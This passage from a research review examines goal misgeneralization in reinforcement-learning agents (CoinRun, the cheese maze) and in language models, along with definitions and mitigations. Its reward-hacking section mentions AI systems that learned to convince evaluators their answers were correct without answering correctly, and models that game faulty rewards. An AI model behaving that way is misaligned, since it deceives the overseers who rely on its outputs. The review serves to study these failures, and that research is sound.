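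One commenter objected that internal workings are part of what people mean by agency. A metal ball moved by a hidden magnet may seem to be heading somewhere on purpose, but the ball on its own is not an agent. Koch's account can handle this case if the observer finds the magnet, because the magnet is a better explanation of the motion. Until then, the account seems to imply that the ball is an agent for that observer, which many people would consider a flaw.

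Shah's objection matters more for AI safety. He accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but said that anyone who adopts it should conclude, "well, I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency". The argument for catastrophic risk is that an AI system will do something it has never done before, and the usual explanation is that it has a goal and will pursue it in the new situation. But if having a goal only means that the system's behavior has been predictable in those terms so far, it is unclear why the prediction should hold in a situation unlike any observed before. Shah thought the case for AI risk needed another foundation, such as details of how the system works, trends in experimental results, or an analysis of inductive biases.

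Koch replied that one can also require an intentional model of a system to predict its behavior out of distribution. He said this requires further assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. He saw these assumptions as additions to the intentional stance, which he thought still explains what people mean when they worry about an AI pursuing a goal. Shah agreed with all of this.

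The agreement does not answer most of Shah's objection. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in training could have predicted its behavior perfectly by assuming that it wanted the coin. The intentional stance gave them no reason to assume instead that it wanted to reach the end of the level.

### Agents and devices

The 2022 paper replaces the informal judgment with a definition based on a probability calculation. Krueger proposed this definition, so its resemblance to Koch's view of agency isn't evidence that it came from Koch.

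The calculation compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through. The first is that an agent produced it by pursuing some reward function R. The second is that a "device" d produced it, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any goal. Since nobody knows which R or d is the right one, Langosco and colleagues average over all the candidates, weighting each by a prior probability w:

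$$P_{\text{agents}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{devices}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and the agent mixture gives its trajectories there a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goals the policy was probably pursuing.

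This distinguishes the two kinds of failure because it weighs an agent explanation against a device explanation. The result depends on the priors, though. If the list of possible goals included a reward like R_π for every policy, with enough weight, the stuck agent would again count as pursuing its goal. Telling a bias from a strange preference therefore requires deciding which goals to put on the list.

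Laurent Orseau ran a test of the definition in a gridworld, a 20-by-20 maze of squares in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The possible goals were essentially the accessible squares, all equally likely. A device could see only what kind of square lay ahead of it and chose its move from that. Both kinds of policy could also make random moves some of the time. The results for four types of trajectory were:

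| Type of trajectory | −log p, agents | −log p, devices | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. In the misgeneralizing case, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. With natural logarithms, the agent mixture makes the trajectory e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable than the device mixture does. For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in the other direction, which favors devices by about 20 to 1. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an agent produced the trajectory is about 5%, which is consistent with the table's 6.7% given the rounding. The calculation also classifies the robust policy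 as an agent, and only its high reward distinguishes it from the misgeneralizing one.

The researchers constructed these trajectories to represent each type, rather than taking them from a trained network. For goal misgeneralization, they used the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, imitating the trained maze agents. For the capability failure, they used 50 random moves, switching to a memorized route if the path crossed it. The test therefore shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly when the researchers already know the answer.

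Even so, the device mixture only narrowly beat the agent mixture on the capability failure. Its score was almost exactly the negative log-probability of fifty random choices among four moves, which is 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. So it seems to have explained the wandering no better than chance. A policy that failed in a more regular way, such as by always turning left at a wall, would have been a more informative test.

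Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has limited practical use. A sensible prior over goals is hard to choose, and the computation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. The division into agents and devices is also restrictive and doesn't naturally fit systems made up of several agents. For the video-game agents, they instead propose a plausible proxy for each game and grant that other objectives might also explain the behavior.

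The calculation also needs trajectories from the test environment, so it can identify a wrong goal only after the agent has acted on it. To predict during training which goal an agent will pursue later, researchers would still need what Shah asked for, some knowledge of the agent's inductive biases or internal workings.

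## What has later research made of the results?

Rohin Shah reviewed the 2021 experiments in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of research, and was glad that someone had finally run them. He especially liked CoinRun because the agent's skills had clearly carried over but its objective had not. Shah had advised the team, so his review was not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the agent that ignores the coin to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training data.

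In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the source of the group's new term, Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning with a definition that needs only a way of scoring a model's outputs. They count a model as capable of a task if minor tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would get it to do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended task but competently does a different one. This is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test levels. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

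One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions with two unknown variables. In each dialogue, the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered only after the user told it. Because the computer asked a question before answering in every sample dialogue, the prompt was as consistent with always asking a question first as with asking only for unknown values.

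Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it must have been hitting nearly all of its coins by accident.

### Does the network notice what it ignores?

An agent that walks past the cheese might not detect it, or might detect it and go elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues investigated this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project supervised by Alex Turner. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese at random spots in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner of the maze.

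They ran it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted 82.4% of its choices. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the walk. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

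They then looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

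They could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to its position.

In 2021, Koch doubted that anyone would find one part of a network that the rest was optimizing for. Mini and colleagues didn't find one. Their findings look more like the mixture of competing drives that Koch attributed to humans, although some of what they found was orderly enough to edit by hand.

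The CoinRun network may be different. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help when it was uncertain. The mentor was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for it at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked at least as well as asking when uncertain.

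To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. The controller that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The other, which saw only the agent's internal features, asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to be responding to ledges. They took this to suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all.

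That is indirect evidence, since a controller can fail to use a signal that exists, and the 2021 visualizations showed features that responded to coins. Still, a difference between the two games would make sense. The cheese moved around within its region during training, so the maze agent had to look for it, whereas the CoinRun agent could always collect its reward by running right.

### Which proxy will an agent learn?

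The original maze tests suggested that agents prefer color to shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek tested this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, so the apparent preference for color over shape was partly an accident of training.

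Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. Their agents saw the maze in more detail (128 by 128 pixels for an 8-by-8 maze, compared with 64 by 64 for Procgen's 25-by-25 grid), which may have made shapes easier to learn. They trained 298 agents to reach colored objects, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

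The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, like a chess rating. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training on a second object did not erase the first goal. Agents continued to favor features of the earlier object, even ones the new object lacked.

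Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model simulates how the value of each feature changes during training, using 57 parameters shared by all the agents. After fitting it only to agents trained in one stage, they could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. This is close to what Shah had asked for in his exchange with Koch. But the study covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and one family of mazes, and each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for the single seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make it a real weakness.

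### Attempts to prevent the failure

Placing some coins randomly during training had worked well in CoinRun, but only because the researchers knew what to vary. In 2023, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without this knowledge. Their agent first trained on standard levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. From this it formed two hypotheses about the true reward, one that it was for reaching the right-hand end and the other that it was for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method requires levels that tell the two goals apart, but not rewards in those levels. The algorithm belongs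 to Armstrong's company, so the result is hard for others to build on.

The strongest work on prevention since then is by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Krueger, who worked on the 2022 paper, is one of the authors. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

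Here V is the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over all levels. Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in only one level in 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average, and real training is rarely precise enough to rule out such a small loss.

Minimax regret training instead minimizes worst-case regret. An adversary chooses the levels, and if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels where the cheese is far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works in the ideal case. A perfect policy that can see the whole level has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including mixes that never occurred in training.

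They tested practical approximations in rebuilt versions of the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game, and in a new maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish. The agent trains on high-regret levels stored by the adversary, which also edits them in the more advanced version. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals, or 1% in the maze with the dish. In the rebuilt cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

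In the keys-and-chests game, the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training where chests were rare. The adversary has to estimate the best possible return in each level, and it did so from the agent's own best attempts. The agent seldom did well by chance in those conditions, so the estimates were poor. When the researchers supplied the exact best return, which few designers of real tasks could do, the same method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

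Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance, but they assume that the agent can train on levels that tell the goals apart and that the reward in those levels is correct. The adversary can't select such levels if they never come up, although one variant succeeded by creating them through its edits. Trinh and colleagues' method doesn't need such levels while the agent trains, but it needs a competent mentor afterwards.

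### Language models

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) cite the CoinRun work and produce a similar split between skill and behavior in small language models. They first trained a model on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model spoke as each character about half the time.

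They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of character. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Alice earned more reward, so the training selected Alice along with her refusals.

In a variation, each character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. It could only do this reliably by knowing the right answer, so this is better evidence of a goal than refusal, which could mean that the model had simply stopped working on label B. Training on one label again reduced performance on the other. But the researchers introduced the bad behavior themselves, and they say that it may not closely resemble natural failures.

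*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, includes a lemma that generalizes the point of Koch's red-arrow maze. Both the lemma and the maze show that an agent may learn the wrong goal, but neither shows how likely this is.

### How it differs from reward hacking

Much of the recent worry about language models concerns reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a faulty reward without doing what its designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Those systems succeeded at what the feedback rewarded, whereas in goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the system scores poorly on the training reward.

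Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agent because the reward was right in all of them, but if an agent's reward is wrong, more training on it can make its behavior worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid games to language models and finds that the problem persists in models of up to 14 billion parameters, despite changes to the prompts and the training method.

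*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both a misspecified reward and goal misgeneralization, and it can be hard to tell which one it has. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Perhaps its training included few such questions and it learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice. Even one of InstructGPT's developers could only guess whether they would have, whereas anyone can check what the reward would have been in CoinRun.

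### Is it just shortcut learning?

Researchers already used the term "shortcut learning" for models that rely on features which happen to work in training. For example, an image classifier may recognize wolves by the snow in the background. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning, and Shah and colleagues go further and count the snow classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see a difference of emphasis, because the shortcut in goal misgeneralization is a reward function that the agent seems to pursue.

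Shah and colleagues' broad definition weakens the claim that the 2022 paper contains the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, because it covers earlier examples such as the snow classifier from 2016. The claim is safer as Langosco and colleagues state it later in the paper, where they limit it to deep reinforcement learning.

The best argument for a separate category is that the usual remedies could backfire. Richard Ngo, who had mentored Koch, and his co-authors make this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned idea of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world should reduce incompetent behavior, but if its idea of what is rewarding is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. A snow-detecting classifier does not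 pose this danger. The CoinRun agent is not known to pose it either, since there is no evidence that it plans.

It is also unclear how far results from small games apply to capable systems. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, so these are weak evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. Their best reply is a case that nobody had designed for this purpose. Another DeepMind team had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world, often alongside an expert bot that it could follow. When the bot instead visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could see its reward falling the whole time, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.
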